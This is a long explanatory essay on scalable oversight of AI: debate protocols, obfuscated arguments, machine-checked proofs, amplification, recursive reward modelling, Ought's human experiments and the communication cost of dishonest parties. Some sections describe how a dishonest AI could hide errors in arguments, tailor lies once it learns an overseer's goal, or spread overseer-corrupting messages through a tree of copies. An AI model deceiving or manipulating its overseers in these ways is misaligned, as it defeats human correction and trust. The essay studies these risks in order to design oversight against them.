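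For any question that an efficient debate can settle, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Judges who read more can settle harder questions. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes PSPACE and many problems whose written proofs may be exponentially long.

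### The limit on circuit size after November 2026

*Debate is efficient with your time* also explains why nobody had proved that judges must read much more than log₂ *n* bits. Suppose someone proved that a judge needs at least log₂ *n* + 6 bits for some function in NP. Cross-examination needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits if a circuit with *s* gates computes the function, so log₂ *s* would have to be at least log₂ *n* + 3, and every such circuit would need at least 8*n* gates. When the paper appeared, the highest proven minimum for any function in NP was about 5*n* gates, so proving even this small bound on debate would have been a breakthrough in circuit theory.

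The figure of 5*n* is no longer the record. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that settles how fast computers can multiply large grids of numbers. One step concerns checking whether all the entries in a list are different. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that two outside mathematicians noticed that this step also answered an old question about circuits, a connection nobody at OpenAI had spotted.

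OpenAI's machine-checked proof covers a different kind of network. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) adds a machine-checked proof that carries the result over to ordinary circuits. For a list of 2^*w* entries with 2*w* bits each, and *n* bits in total, any circuit needs more than

(*n* × *w*^η − 3*n*) / 4

gates once *w* is large enough. The exponent η is a positive number that the proof does not specify. As lists get longer, the minimum eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of *n*, including 5*n* and 8*n*. If η is tiny, however, this may happen only for astronomically long lists.

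Proving that a judge needs log₂ *n* + 6 bits, or log₂ *n* plus any other fixed number, would therefore no longer break the record for circuits. The formula log₂ *s* + 3 and the PSPACE/poly theorem are unaffected, because their proofs do not use the old record. Judges can also still read very little under the new result. Go Check Yourself describes a circuit for the list problem with at most 4*n*² gates, so a judge can settle a debate about a million-bit list by reading 45 bits.

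### Why the economic bounds still hold

These small numbers are consistent with the economic bounds because debaters start out with information that the economic theorems divide among the parties. In the flood example, the task is to show that none of 1,048,576 schemes is both feasible and acceptable. If the system has one list and the overseer has the other, they must exchange at least 1,048,576 bits in the worst case. In a debate where both debaters can see both lists, Alice says there is no match, and Bob replies with the number of a scheme. The judge reads that 20-bit number and looks up the scheme on each list. Bob wins if the scheme is marked "yes" on both lists, and otherwise Alice wins.

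The judge has read 22 bits, the minimum for two lists of this length. But somebody first had to give the debaters both lists, and Bob may have searched a million entries to find a match. Debate query complexity doesn't count either of these steps or the length of the transcript.

The result changes if only the judge knows which schemes are acceptable. Bob can then name feasible schemes but does not know which of them the judge would accept, and Alice does not know whether her claim that there is no match is true. Competition does not help, because neither can reveal a fact that both lack. When counting bits, we can treat the two debaters as a single party that knows the list of feasible schemes. The economic bound applies again, so the debaters and the judge must exchange at least 1,048,576 bits in the worst case, if we count the judge's choices of where to look as messages. Irving and colleagues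 similarly point out that debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

Debate can still reduce how much the judge must read if the debaters can predict what the judge wants. Bob can then name the feasible scheme he most expects the judge to accept, and the judge decides the debate with one bit, by accepting or rejecting it. But if the judge wants something unusual that neither debater expects, Bob may overlook the only scheme that satisfies the judge, who will wrongly conclude that none does. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists as an open problem how questions about human values affect the amount the judge must read.

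### Obfuscated arguments

The main objection to debate is that real debaters have limited computing power. An honest debater may know that an argument contains an error and still be unable to find it. Beth Barnes called this the "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

Suppose Alice says that 1,649 is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is about 40.6, so Alice splits the numbers from 2 to 40 into four groups and says that none contains a factor. Bob picks the group from 11 to 20 and then names 17 as a factor. The judge divides 1,649 by 17, gets 97, and decides for Bob.

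Now suppose the number is the product of two secret primes with 300 digits each. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors. Alice still says that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into groups and says that no group contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one group, but to find out which, he would have to find a factor, and nobody has published a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer. If he picks a group at random in each round, he is about as likely to succeed as somebody who guesses a 300-digit factor.

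In this example the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test too, but many questions have no shortcut a judge could follow. For those questions, the judge sees only that Alice has an argument and that Bob cannot say what is wrong with it. Letting Bob win whenever he insists there must be an error somewhere would not solve the problem, because he could say the same about a correct argument.

Factoring may not stay hard. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, is "virtually certain" that AI companies have unpublished results relevant to breaking codes, though he is much less sure what they are. Any search that is too hard for both debaters could hide an error in the same way, so the objection does not depend on factoring.

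Alice cannot hide an error in a trillion-gate circuit if Bob has enough computing power to check every gate. The problem arises when the argument is too long for anybody to write out, such as one that checks every possible factor of the 600-digit number, which would take about 10^300 steps. Debates that split claims into smaller claims are attractive because Alice never has to write out such an argument in full, but that also leaves Bob unable to check all of it.

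### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to make Alice write everything down. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debaters must produce a complete argument that people could check. The honest debater needs only about as much computing power as it takes to go through that argument, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that a single judgement can be enough.

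The drawback is the length of the argument. Suppose each claim rests on 99 smaller claims, each of those rests on 99 more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level then has about 941 billion claims (99^6), and Alice has to support all of them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that proposes a large change to a computer program. The system would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In an ordinary debate, it would need to explain only the parts that its opponent questioned.

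### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that Bob does not have to find the error. Alice still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She earns a reward proportional to the error if she has the direction right, and loses the same amount if she has it wrong. They continue with the claim she chose, and in the last round the judge's view replaces Bob's estimate.

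Suppose Alice's conclusion requires 100 smaller claims to be true, and one of them is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each claim a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. Alice can challenge one of the claims and say that 99% is too low, but even if she is right, Bob is off by only one percentage point. If she hides another error among 100 claims in the next round, the difference shrinks to a hundredth of a percentage point, so she can gain very little by hiding errors that she could not find herself.

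However, Bob could say the same if all 100 claims were true. Alice would know that he was wrong about the conclusion, but each estimate would again be off by only one percentage point. The debate cannot distinguish a correct argument of this kind from a false one, so it rejects both. An honest Alice needs an argument less sensitive to small errors, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable.

For example, suppose Alice says that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. To deny this, Bob has to cast doubt on a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If he spreads the doubt evenly, he gives each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong. If the studies are sound, Alice can choose any favourable one and expose an error of 25 percentage points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure sensitivity by a number ρ. If no smaller claim's probability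 changes by more than ε, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. Here ρ is 4, but it is 100 for a conclusion that needs all 100 claims to be true.

Stability limits which true claims Alice can defend, but the protection against false claims does not depend on it. If the only good argument for a flood scheme is a long one in which every step matters, the judge will reject the scheme even if it is safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when each step rests on an imprecise human judgement.

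Bob also needs extra computing power, and the bound on the amount grows with *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each split. This expression is 128 for two claims and about 10.7 billion for ten. For the 100 claims in the examples above, it would have more than 90 digits. In practice, the guarantee covers only debates that split each claim into a few parts.

The guarantee also applies only on average over many questions, so the judge can still get some of them wrong. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but doesn't give a way to find it, because the procedure that constructs the strategy uses the true answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds something similar. Three of the authors also found an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem, and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

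### Checking claims at random

Li and colleagues found a simpler method for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, and Alice loses if he is right. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues with that claim.

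Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support a drug. If most of the studies do not support it, the true number is at most 49, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, and Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false one. If she had said that 50 studies supported the drug, one false claim could be enough to overturn the conclusion, and Bob's chance of picking it would be only 1 in 50. Requiring ρ to be at most 4 allows the first argument and rules out the second.

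If there are six levels of claims and Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false claim at each, he reaches a false claim at the bottom at least once in 4,096 debates on average. About 19,000 debates would catch a lie with 99% probability, whereas checking everything would mean checking 941 billion claims. The guarantee holds for each question. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does, and Bob never has to work out where the error is.

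Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if the only way to learn what a person would judge is to ask. When ρ is 4 at each of six levels, a method needs at least about 4,000 questions to be right 99% of the time, far more than the 43 bits for a trillion-gate circuit. In cross-examination, Bob has enough computing power to find the faulty gate, and everyone knows the rules the gates follow. In Li and colleagues' setting, the only way to find a false claim at the bottom is to ask for human judgements until one contradicts Alice.

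The 4,000 questions include those Bob asks as well as those that come up in front of the judge. If Bob could reliably predict the judge's answers, he could do most of the searching without taking up the judge's time. The amount of human judgement debate needs therefore depends on how well the debaters already know the judge's standards, as it did for the list of acceptable flood schemes.

Another approach, the interactive proof, does not need Bob. The judge questions a single system, choosing questions that make a false claim very likely to lead to a contradiction. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends this method to computations that rely on human judgements. According to Li and colleagues, it works if errors in a small share of those judgements would not change the result, or if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition resembles stability, and human judgements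 may not meet the second.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematical proofs are rarely stable, because one false step can ruin the conclusion. But if a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Readers then don't need an opponent to look for errors, and they don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. They still have to trust the checking program and read the specification, which is the exact statement proved, and the definitions it uses.

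The proof can be far longer than anyone would want to read. The Lean files behind OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication contain 257,771 lines. *Go Check Yourself* ran them through two independent checking programs, and both accepted them.

Machine-checked proofs can also cover software, for example by showing that a memory error cannot crash a program. Experts can take years to write such proofs by hand. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI systems that can write proofs at least as long as OpenAI's could greatly reduce this work.

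People who rely on verified software do not have to read the proof, but they need to know what it covers. Suppose a proof shows that programs built from a certain library, a collection of ready-made code, cannot crash because of a memory error. The proof might assume that the programs do only one thing at a time and that their inputs stay below a set size. The guarantee would then not apply to a program that does several things at once or takes larger inputs. The proof also does not rule out other kinds of error, so a program could still calculate the wrong flood level.

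A specification can also differ from what people think it means. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's machine-checked proof covered a weaker theorem than the company had announced. Anthropic used AI models, not people or a mechanical check, to compare its formal proof with the printed version.

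Aaronson considers minor differences between formal and printed proofs trivial, and assumes that proofs from these two companies are correct unless he learns otherwise. This is reasonable for famous problems, because many experts know exactly what must be proved and would notice if the formal statement differed in substance. Few people would notice a gap in the specification of an ordinary software library, so the library's users have more reason to read the specification closely.

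An overseer who relies on a checked proof can skip the proof itself but still has to read the specification and decide whether it captures what they want. This is quick when the requirement is simple and general. One definition of a memory error, for example, can serve for thousands of programs. But a specification of a good flood scheme would have to include everything the city cares about, so the overseer would again face the problem of conveying human values.

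Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining Lean proofs for mathematical claims with prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. For a flood scheme, a proof could establish that a program correctly calculates the water level from a given amount of rain, and a debate could address whether the rainfall forecast is realistic. The debaters could also argue over whether the formal statement describes the right calculation, which Lean cannot check.

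## The view that many limited judgements can be combined: amplification and recursive oversight

A debate follows a single path through an argument, whereas amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed, covers the whole argument by dividing it among many assistants, so that each handles a piece small enough to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person could ask one assistant which design is more useful, another which costs less and a third what could go wrong with each. The assistant working on costs could then ask others about construction and maintenance. Combining the replies involves value judgements, such as which risks the city should accept.

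The assistants are copies of an AI system that at first answers at random and gradually learns to give the combined answers directly. Its early replies are useless, so at first it learns only what the person could have answered alone. The person can then use the system's answers to answer slightly harder questions, which the system also learns. If all goes well, the final system approximates a huge team of copies of the person, although it may reach its answers in a completely different way.

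### What each participant reads

The team forms a tree with the person at the top. Its branching factor *b* is the number of assistants each participant asks, and its depth *d* is the number of levels below the top. The number of participants is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* = (*b*^(*d* + 1) − 1) / (*b* − 1).

If a question takes *q* bits and a reply takes *r* bits, a participant who asks *b* others reads *q* + *b* × *r* bits. If *b* is 10, questions take 200 bits and replies take 100, each participant reads 1,200 bits, or about 25 words. Assistants at the bottom ask nobody, and each reads its question and 1,000 bits of the original record.

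| Levels below the top | Participants | Length of the record (bits) | Bits all participants read | Bits the person at the top reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10,000 | 13,200 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,111 | 1 million | 1.33 million | 1,200 |
| 6 | 1,111,111 | 1 billion | 1.33 billion | 1,200 |

Reading the billion-bit record would take one person about two months without a break. Amplification divides this reading among participants. The person at the top reads 25 words, but the participants together read a third more than the record contains.

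*Factored Cognition*, from the research organization Ought, describes a tree in which everyone has 15 minutes and can ask 100 assistants for help. With three levels of assistants, the person at the top would spend 15 minutes and draw on almost 29 years of work.

Christiano and his co-authors tested the training method on five toy problems, with a simple program in place of the person. In one problem, every string of six binary digits had a value of −1, 0 or 1, and the system had to add up the values of all strings that matched a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where an asterisk can stand for either digit. The program replaced the first asterisk with 0 and then with 1, asked for the total in each case, and added the two replies, each of which was a single small number.

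The system learned all five tasks. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split questions and combine replies, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. The method can therefore work when somebody already knows a good way to split the task. Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiments did not test whether people can split real tasks this way.

### Recursive reward modelling

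Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, apply a similar idea to judging work. Suppose people want to train a system to write novels but don't have time to read every draft. They first train assistants on easier jobs, such as summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. People then use these reports to rate the drafts, and use the ratings to train the system. Once trained, it could help people evaluate something harder. With each level, assistants do a larger share of the evaluation.

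The assistants must cover every aspect that matters. If none of them checks for plagiarism, the novelist could copy whole chapters without lowering its rating. Leike and his co-authors suggest having one assistant propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for omissions. Pointing out one omission can be much easier than showing that there are none.

They also leave open whether errors build up from level to level. If each of 1,111 participants independently makes a mistake one time in a thousand, the chance that nobody does is 33%. A few mistakes may hardly affect an estimate of total cost, but one could ruin a proof. Dishonest assistants could also choose where to place their mistakes, as in the obfuscated arguments that are a problem for debate.

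### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

William Saunders, a researcher behind Ought's experiments, pointed out that researchers discussing amplification have had two very different overseers in mind. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each question and can read as much as that time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only messages from a fixed, finite list, and passes anything else to other assistants without looking at it.

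Christiano has speculated that a list of 10^8 possible messages would probably be safe and that one of 10^30 would probably be unsafe. A message chosen from these lists carries about 27 or 100 bits respectively, equivalent to about two or seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Even the 100-bit replies in the tree above would reach the size he considered probably unsafe.

The limits are this severe for security reasons. Some messages might mislead or threaten an overseer so effectively that the overseer began to work against the task. Copies of an overseer share the same weaknesses, so one corrupted copy could pass the message on to others. The risk also grows with the size of the tree. If each participant had a one-in-a-million chance of meeting such a message, a tree of 1,111,111 participants would have about a 67% chance of containing at least one corrupted member. If only 10^8 messages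 were possible, people could check in advance how the overseer would respond to each one in about three years, at one message per second, but checking 10^30 would be impossible.

Short messages also prevent overseers from using knowledge they cannot put into words. People can often tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how, and translators rely on their sense of the whole sentence. An overseer who sees only a few pixels or words at a time needs explicit rules instead.

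Christiano tried a game in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. They support their claims with simpler and simpler ones, such as that a cat has pointed ears and that two lines meet at a certain angle, until the judge can settle the dispute by looking at one pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, which suggests that amplification could classify pictures too. But the debaters must be able to describe what distinguishes the possible answers, which they may not be able to do for two similar faces. Christiano accepts that low-bandwidth overseers would be worse at tasks such as translation, but thinks they could learn to use the work of human translators safely.

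High-bandwidth oversight lets people use their common sense, and developers could try it now. Low-bandwidth oversight may be safer in very large trees, but someone must first work out how to break every task into tiny steps, which is difficult even for questions that seem simple. For example, an assistant could split "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action serves them best?" It would then pursue its own estimate of the user's values, even if that estimate was wrong.

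One suggested compromise is for a tree of high-bandwidth overseers to write the rules that low-bandwidth overseers follow. A corrupted tree could hide a harmful message in the rules and mislead the people who check them. However, a fairly small tree might be enough to write good rules and would be less likely to become corrupted. Christiano's safety limits are guesses, so it is unclear how short messages need to be.

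### Ought's experiments with people

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought studied whether people could solve problems when each saw only a small part. Ought (2018) describes two web apps for this research. Mosaic let people split questions into trees, and Relay passed a problem along a line of people.

In the Relay experiment, each person worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to someone new. *Solving math problems by relay* reports that groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled receiving ten-page documents and sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading. They made the most progress when earlier players had left a self-contained step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder because it often required understanding both the problem and the code. An organizer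 considered the experiment inconclusive because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the difficulties.

A later experiment (Ought, 2020) tested whether people could evaluate an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert chose quotations to undermine it. Each judge evaluated only one step, such as whether certain quotations supported one of the smaller claims, without seeing the review or the other steps. A claim passed only if every step seemed sound.

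Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 claims, of which 24 were true. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges saw the most detailed arguments, their combined verdicts accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the results, and other rules did worse. Under one, 40% of the accepted claims were false. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

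Many of the errors arose because the missing context would not fit into a short message. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations used the words "kids" and "brats", and the judges could not know that Ebert meant immature adults. The evidence against the claim was scattered through the review, and the second expert could not fit it into a quotation of about 200 characters. Other reviews showed that a film was good or innovative through two paragraphs of description, without stating it in any one sentence.

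Some of these problems came from the rules of the experiment. The second expert could only quote the review, so they could not explain that a step in the argument was missing. Ought proposed allowing explanations and using larger trees, but the experiment tested neither.

In 2022, Ought released tools for writing programs that combine many calls to language models. A later project, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, trains an AI system to divide hard tasks into pieces that a weaker model can handle. It rewards the system for correct final answers, which requires a way to check them. The project also raises the question of whether good behaviour on every piece guarantees good behaviour on the whole task. Current AI models can read an entire film review at once, so the restriction Ought placed on its judges would not limit them, but people supervising these models still face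 a similar restriction when the record runs to millions of words.

### Feedback on parts of a long task

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested that hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a high-level system sets goals and lower-level systems carry them out, could help with oversight. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, people can train such a system even if they can reliably judge only short pieces of its work.

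Suppose an AI system writes essays containing 20 arguments of 100 words each, and a person can judge at most 100 words. The person can read either one argument or an outline listing all 20. Yan and Lipton show that scores for individual arguments are enough to train both the part of the system that writes the outline and the part that fills it in.

This works because, in the model, the essay's quality is the sum of the quality of its parts. Training also gives a large bonus for finishing each argument at the point set in the outline. Without the bonus, the system could earn a high score for an eloquent passage that left the next argument without a foundation. Under these conditions, errors add up instead of multiplying, so if each of the 20 arguments falls one point short, the essay falls 20 points short.

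Feedback on the arguments alone may not be enough if people can say only which of two versions they prefer. Someone could compare two versions of an argument about cost, and two versions of an argument about safety, without revealing which topic the essay should cover. Yan and Lipton prove that in some cases no number of these comparisons is enough, so people must also compare outlines.

People can judge an essay outline by assuming either that the system will write each argument as well as it currently can or that it will write every argument perfectly. Assuming perfection is easier because people don't have to track the system's abilities, but it can favour outlines that the system cannot yet carry out well. In Yan and Lipton's bounds, halving the part of the error that depends on comparisons between arguments takes 4 times as many comparisons if people consider the system's current ability,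 and 16 times as many if they assume perfect execution.

The theory assumes that somebody already knows what good goals look like, and the trained system can be only as good as those goals. It also measures a piece of work by its number of steps, although understanding a step may require knowing all the steps before it. For example, a person who reads only the twelfth argument may not notice that it contradicts the third.

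### Experts who can only rule options out

Specialists can contribute even when none of them can solve the whole problem. A heart specialist may not know what illness a patient has but still be sure that it has nothing to do with the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from judgements like this, which only rule out wrong answers.

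Suppose each question has four possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialty. For each question, the evaluators pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer in their field is right. If the specialist rejects it, the evaluators check whether the AI system chose it. When the system is wrong, it has a one in three chance of having chosen the rejected answer. A system that chooses rejected answers 5% of the time is therefore wrong about 15% of the time, so its accuracy is about 85%. With *K* possible answers, if the system avoids the rejected answer in a proportion *p* of cases, its estimated accuracy is

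(*K* − 1) × *p* − (*K* − 2).

A rejection carries less information than a correct answer. With four equally likely options, ruling one out provides about 0.4 bits, while identifying the right one provides 2. Estimating the accuracy of a system that is right 85% of the time on four-option questions takes about 3.4 times as many rejections as correct answers for the same precision, according to a formula from Yin and his co-authors. With 16 options and a system that is right only 20% of the time, it takes 71 times as many.

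For a set of medical abstracts, the estimated accuracy was 68.8% using rejections alone and 70.4% using correct answers. For a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 categories, the estimates were 10.8% from rejections and 19.4% from correct answers, and the estimate from rejections was much less stable. Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from known answers instead of asking specialists, so these tests do not measure how well the method works when specialists make mistakes.

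Unlike Ought's judges, each specialist reads the whole case, but sends back only one bit. The method estimates average accuracy on multiple-choice questions without identifying which answers are wrong. To settle one case by rejections alone, specialists would have to rule out every option but one. That takes three rejections for four options, but 1,048,575 for the flood schemes in the earlier example.

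### When short messages are enough

The economic and communication bounds also apply within a team of assistants. We can treat any group of them as one party and everyone else as another. The messages between the group and everyone else must contain at least as many bits as two parties would need to exchange to answer the question with the information divided the same way.

Assistants can add up costs using only short messages. If a flood scheme has a million items costing less than $1,000 each, the total is under $1 billion, so any group of assistants can report its subtotal in 30 bits. The toy problem with asterisks has the same structure.

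Other questions need long messages unless the assistants divide the work differently. Suppose two city offices have each promised some of 1,048,576 plots of land to builders, and the mayor wants to know whether any plot has been promised by both. If one group of assistants reads the northern office's files and another reads the southern office's, this is the set disjointness problem. In the worst case, the two groups must send at least 1,048,576 bits in total, so two 100-bit replies would not be enough, however many assistants each group had.

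The assistants could instead divide the work by plot. Each of 1,024 assistants would take 1,024 plots, read both offices' records for them, and report in one bit whether there was a clash. Each assistant would read only 2,048 bits, but together they would read all 2,097,152. The first arrangement needed long messages to convey this information, but here the assistants would read it directly from the files.

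This solution works only if the assistants can open both sets of files. Like debate, it fails if only the overseer knows one of the lists.

Some tasks are hard to divide even when everybody has access to the files. To find a bug, a programmer may need to know what the program is for as well as how it works, and a film critic's opinion may be clear only from the whole review. Someone then has to read much of the material together, or read a summary long enough to preserve the connections between its parts.

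## Does possible dishonesty raise the amount of information needed?

Assistants who divide up a long record spare their overseer from reading it only if their reports are true. The economic bounds also assume honesty. Without that assumption, the amount of communication needed may stay the same, rise slightly or rise exponentially, depending largely on whether anyone else knows what a liar knows.

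### Paying parties to be honest

Fadel and Segal (2009), in *The communication cost of selfishness*, compared the bits a decision takes when everyone is honest with the bits it takes when everyone needs a reason to be. The protocol can pay or charge each party according to what they all say. Economists use three standards to judge whether such payments work:

- **Bayesian:** honesty is each party's best policy on average, given what it expects the others to know.
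- **Ex post:** honesty is best even for a party that finds out everything the others know, as long as the others follow the protocol.
- **Dominant strategy:** honesty is best whatever the others do, even if they act in what *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) calls "a bizarre manner inconsistent with any valuation function".

Suppose Ana values an object at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and Ben values it at anything from 0 to 5. If both are honest, Ana can announce her value in 2 bits, and Ben can then say in 1 bit who should have the object. But this conversation reveals too little to set a price that keeps Ana honest. If the price depended on her announcement, she would choose the winning announcement with the lowest price, so the price must be one fixed number. If the price is below 3, Ben's value is 3.5 and Ana's is 3, she will say 4 and buy the object at a profit. If the price is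 3 or more, Ben's value is 1.5 and Ana's is 2, she will say 1 to avoid buying at a loss.

No 3-bit protocol meets the ex post standard here, but 5 bits are enough. Ben uses 3 of them to say which of five ranges contains his value, and Ana pays a price from that range if she wins. Under the Bayesian standard, the original 3 bits are enough. Ana can pay the average of Ben's possible values below her announcement, which is 1.50 if she announces 3 and all his values are equally likely.

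Fadel and Segal proved that if suitable payments exist, the Bayesian and ex post standards never require more than 2^*C* − 1 bits, where *C* is the number of bits honest parties need. The parties can write down in advance which bit they would send at every fork in the honest protocol, so nobody can adapt a lie to what the others have said. A protocol of *C* bits has at most 2^*C* − 1 forks, and each adds one bit. For *C* = 20, the limit is just over a million bits.

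The increase is much smaller when the goal is to maximize total value. After the honest protocol ends, each party reports how much it values the chosen outcome and receives a payment equal to the sum of the others' reports. Every party then gains when the total rises, so none wants to distort the decision. If each value takes 20 bits to report, two parties need only 40 extra bits, even if reaching the decision required them to reveal a million prices.

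This scheme may pay out more than the decision is worth. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism avoids that by charging each party for the loss its presence causes the others. Lahaie and Parkes (2008), in *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome*, found that checking these charges takes no extra communication in two standard settings with one unit of each good. With several units, it can take about as much communication as repeating the whole procedure once for each party, with that party left out.

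For an AI system, the payments would have to be something the system pursues, such as reward during training.

### An expert who learns the goal too early

Fadel and Segal's example of a manager and an expert is closer to oversight. Suppose a reservoir has 1,048,576 gate settings, each producing a different water level, and only the expert knows which setting produces which level. The manager wants one particular level. If the expert is honest, the manager names the level in 20 bits and the expert names the setting in another 20.

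Suppose the expert privately prefers some settings to others. After the manager names a water level, the expert can give a favourite setting and claim that it produces that level. In the model, the manager cannot observe the level until the payments are final, so no payments can prevent this for every preference the expert might have.

The expert has no reason to lie if they describe all the settings before learning what the manager wants. If the manager is equally likely to want any level, every setting is equally likely to be chosen, whatever the expert reports. But the full description takes about 19 million bits. Fadel and Segal proved that even under the Bayesian standard, no protocol can use fewer than about 0.41 bits per setting, or 425,000 bits here, compared with 40 bits for an honest expert.

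If a system has preferences of its own, an overseer who tells it what they want in order to read less may therefore give it the information it needs to tailor a lie. The bound no longer applies if the overseer can observe the result in time to reward or penalize the system for it, so the example is most relevant to actions whose effects appear late or are hard to see.

Under the ex post standard, possible dishonesty can raise the amount of information needed without limit if one party's information affects what an outcome is worth to another. In another of Fadel and Segal's examples, Ana owns a used car and only she knows its value. The car is worth slightly more to Ben than to her if he is a mechanic, and slightly less if he isn't. If Ben is honest, he can settle who should have the car with 1 bit. To keep a selfish Ben honest, the protocol has to charge him almost exactly what the car is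 worth to Ana. This takes at least 19 bits if she measures its value to 20 bits, and more if she measures it more finely.

### Payments that reveal too much

*Informational Overhead of Incentive Compatibility* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2008) gave the first example in which ex post payments greatly increase communication. Each of *n* people has a value between 0 and 1, written with *k* bits. If every value is at least ½, everybody wins. If exactly one person's value is below ½, everybody else loses, and that person wins if their value is at least their neighbour's minus ½. If two or more values are below ½, everybody loses.

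If *n* people each have a *k*-bit value and report it honestly, they need at most *n* + *k* + 1 bits. Each says whether their value is at least ½, and at most one neighbour then has to state a value in full. But to keep winners honest, each must pay the lowest value at which they would still have won. When everybody wins, this is the neighbour's value minus ½, so the payments reveal everybody's value, which takes at least *n*(*k* − 1) bits. Ten people with 20-bit values need at least 190 bits instead of at most 31, and with finer values the ratio approaches ten. The proof assumes that losers pay nothing.

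The increase in communication can be much smaller for ordinary decisions. Babaioff and colleagues found that ex post payments at most roughly triple the communication needed to sell one object to the highest bidder, or to decide whether a bridge's total benefit covers its cost.

*The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation* (Dobzinski and Ron, 2020) and *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2021) later showed independently that ex post payments can increase communication exponentially even with two parties. In the second paper's example, Bob has a list of *n* bits, and the right outcome depends on one of them and on what Alice wants. If the list has 1,048,576 bits, honest parties need to exchange 23 bits. Alice uses 22 to describe the entry and her wishes, and Bob replies with 1.

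The outcomes are numbered from 1 to *n* + 1. Alice stays honest only if her payment for outcome *i* exceeds her payment for outcome *i* + 1 by about 2^*i* when Bob's *i*th bit is 1, and by almost nothing when it is 0. The binary digits of the difference between her payments for the first and last outcomes therefore encode Bob's whole list. Writing at least one of these two payments must sometimes take *n*/2 bits, which is more than 524,000.

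This example involves stakes as high as 2 to the power of a million. Fadel and Segal proved that if two parties have values with γ bits of precision, suitable ex post payments add at most 2(γ + 1) bits, which is 42 bits for 20-bit values. An overseer and a single system would therefore face an exponential increase of this kind only if their values needed extraordinary precision. This limit does not cover the manager and expert, because no payments could make the expert honest under the ex post standard.

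Dobzinski and Ron also found an example with three parties in which the payments are short but hard to compute, because computing them requires checking whether two lists share an entry. Random payments can often avoid this difficulty. If a payment equals the area under a curve, the protocol can measure the curve's height at one random point and charge an amount that is right on average. In the settings they studied, the number of bits then grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of parties and the number of bits needed if every party is honest. This works only if the parties care about their average gain and not about risk.

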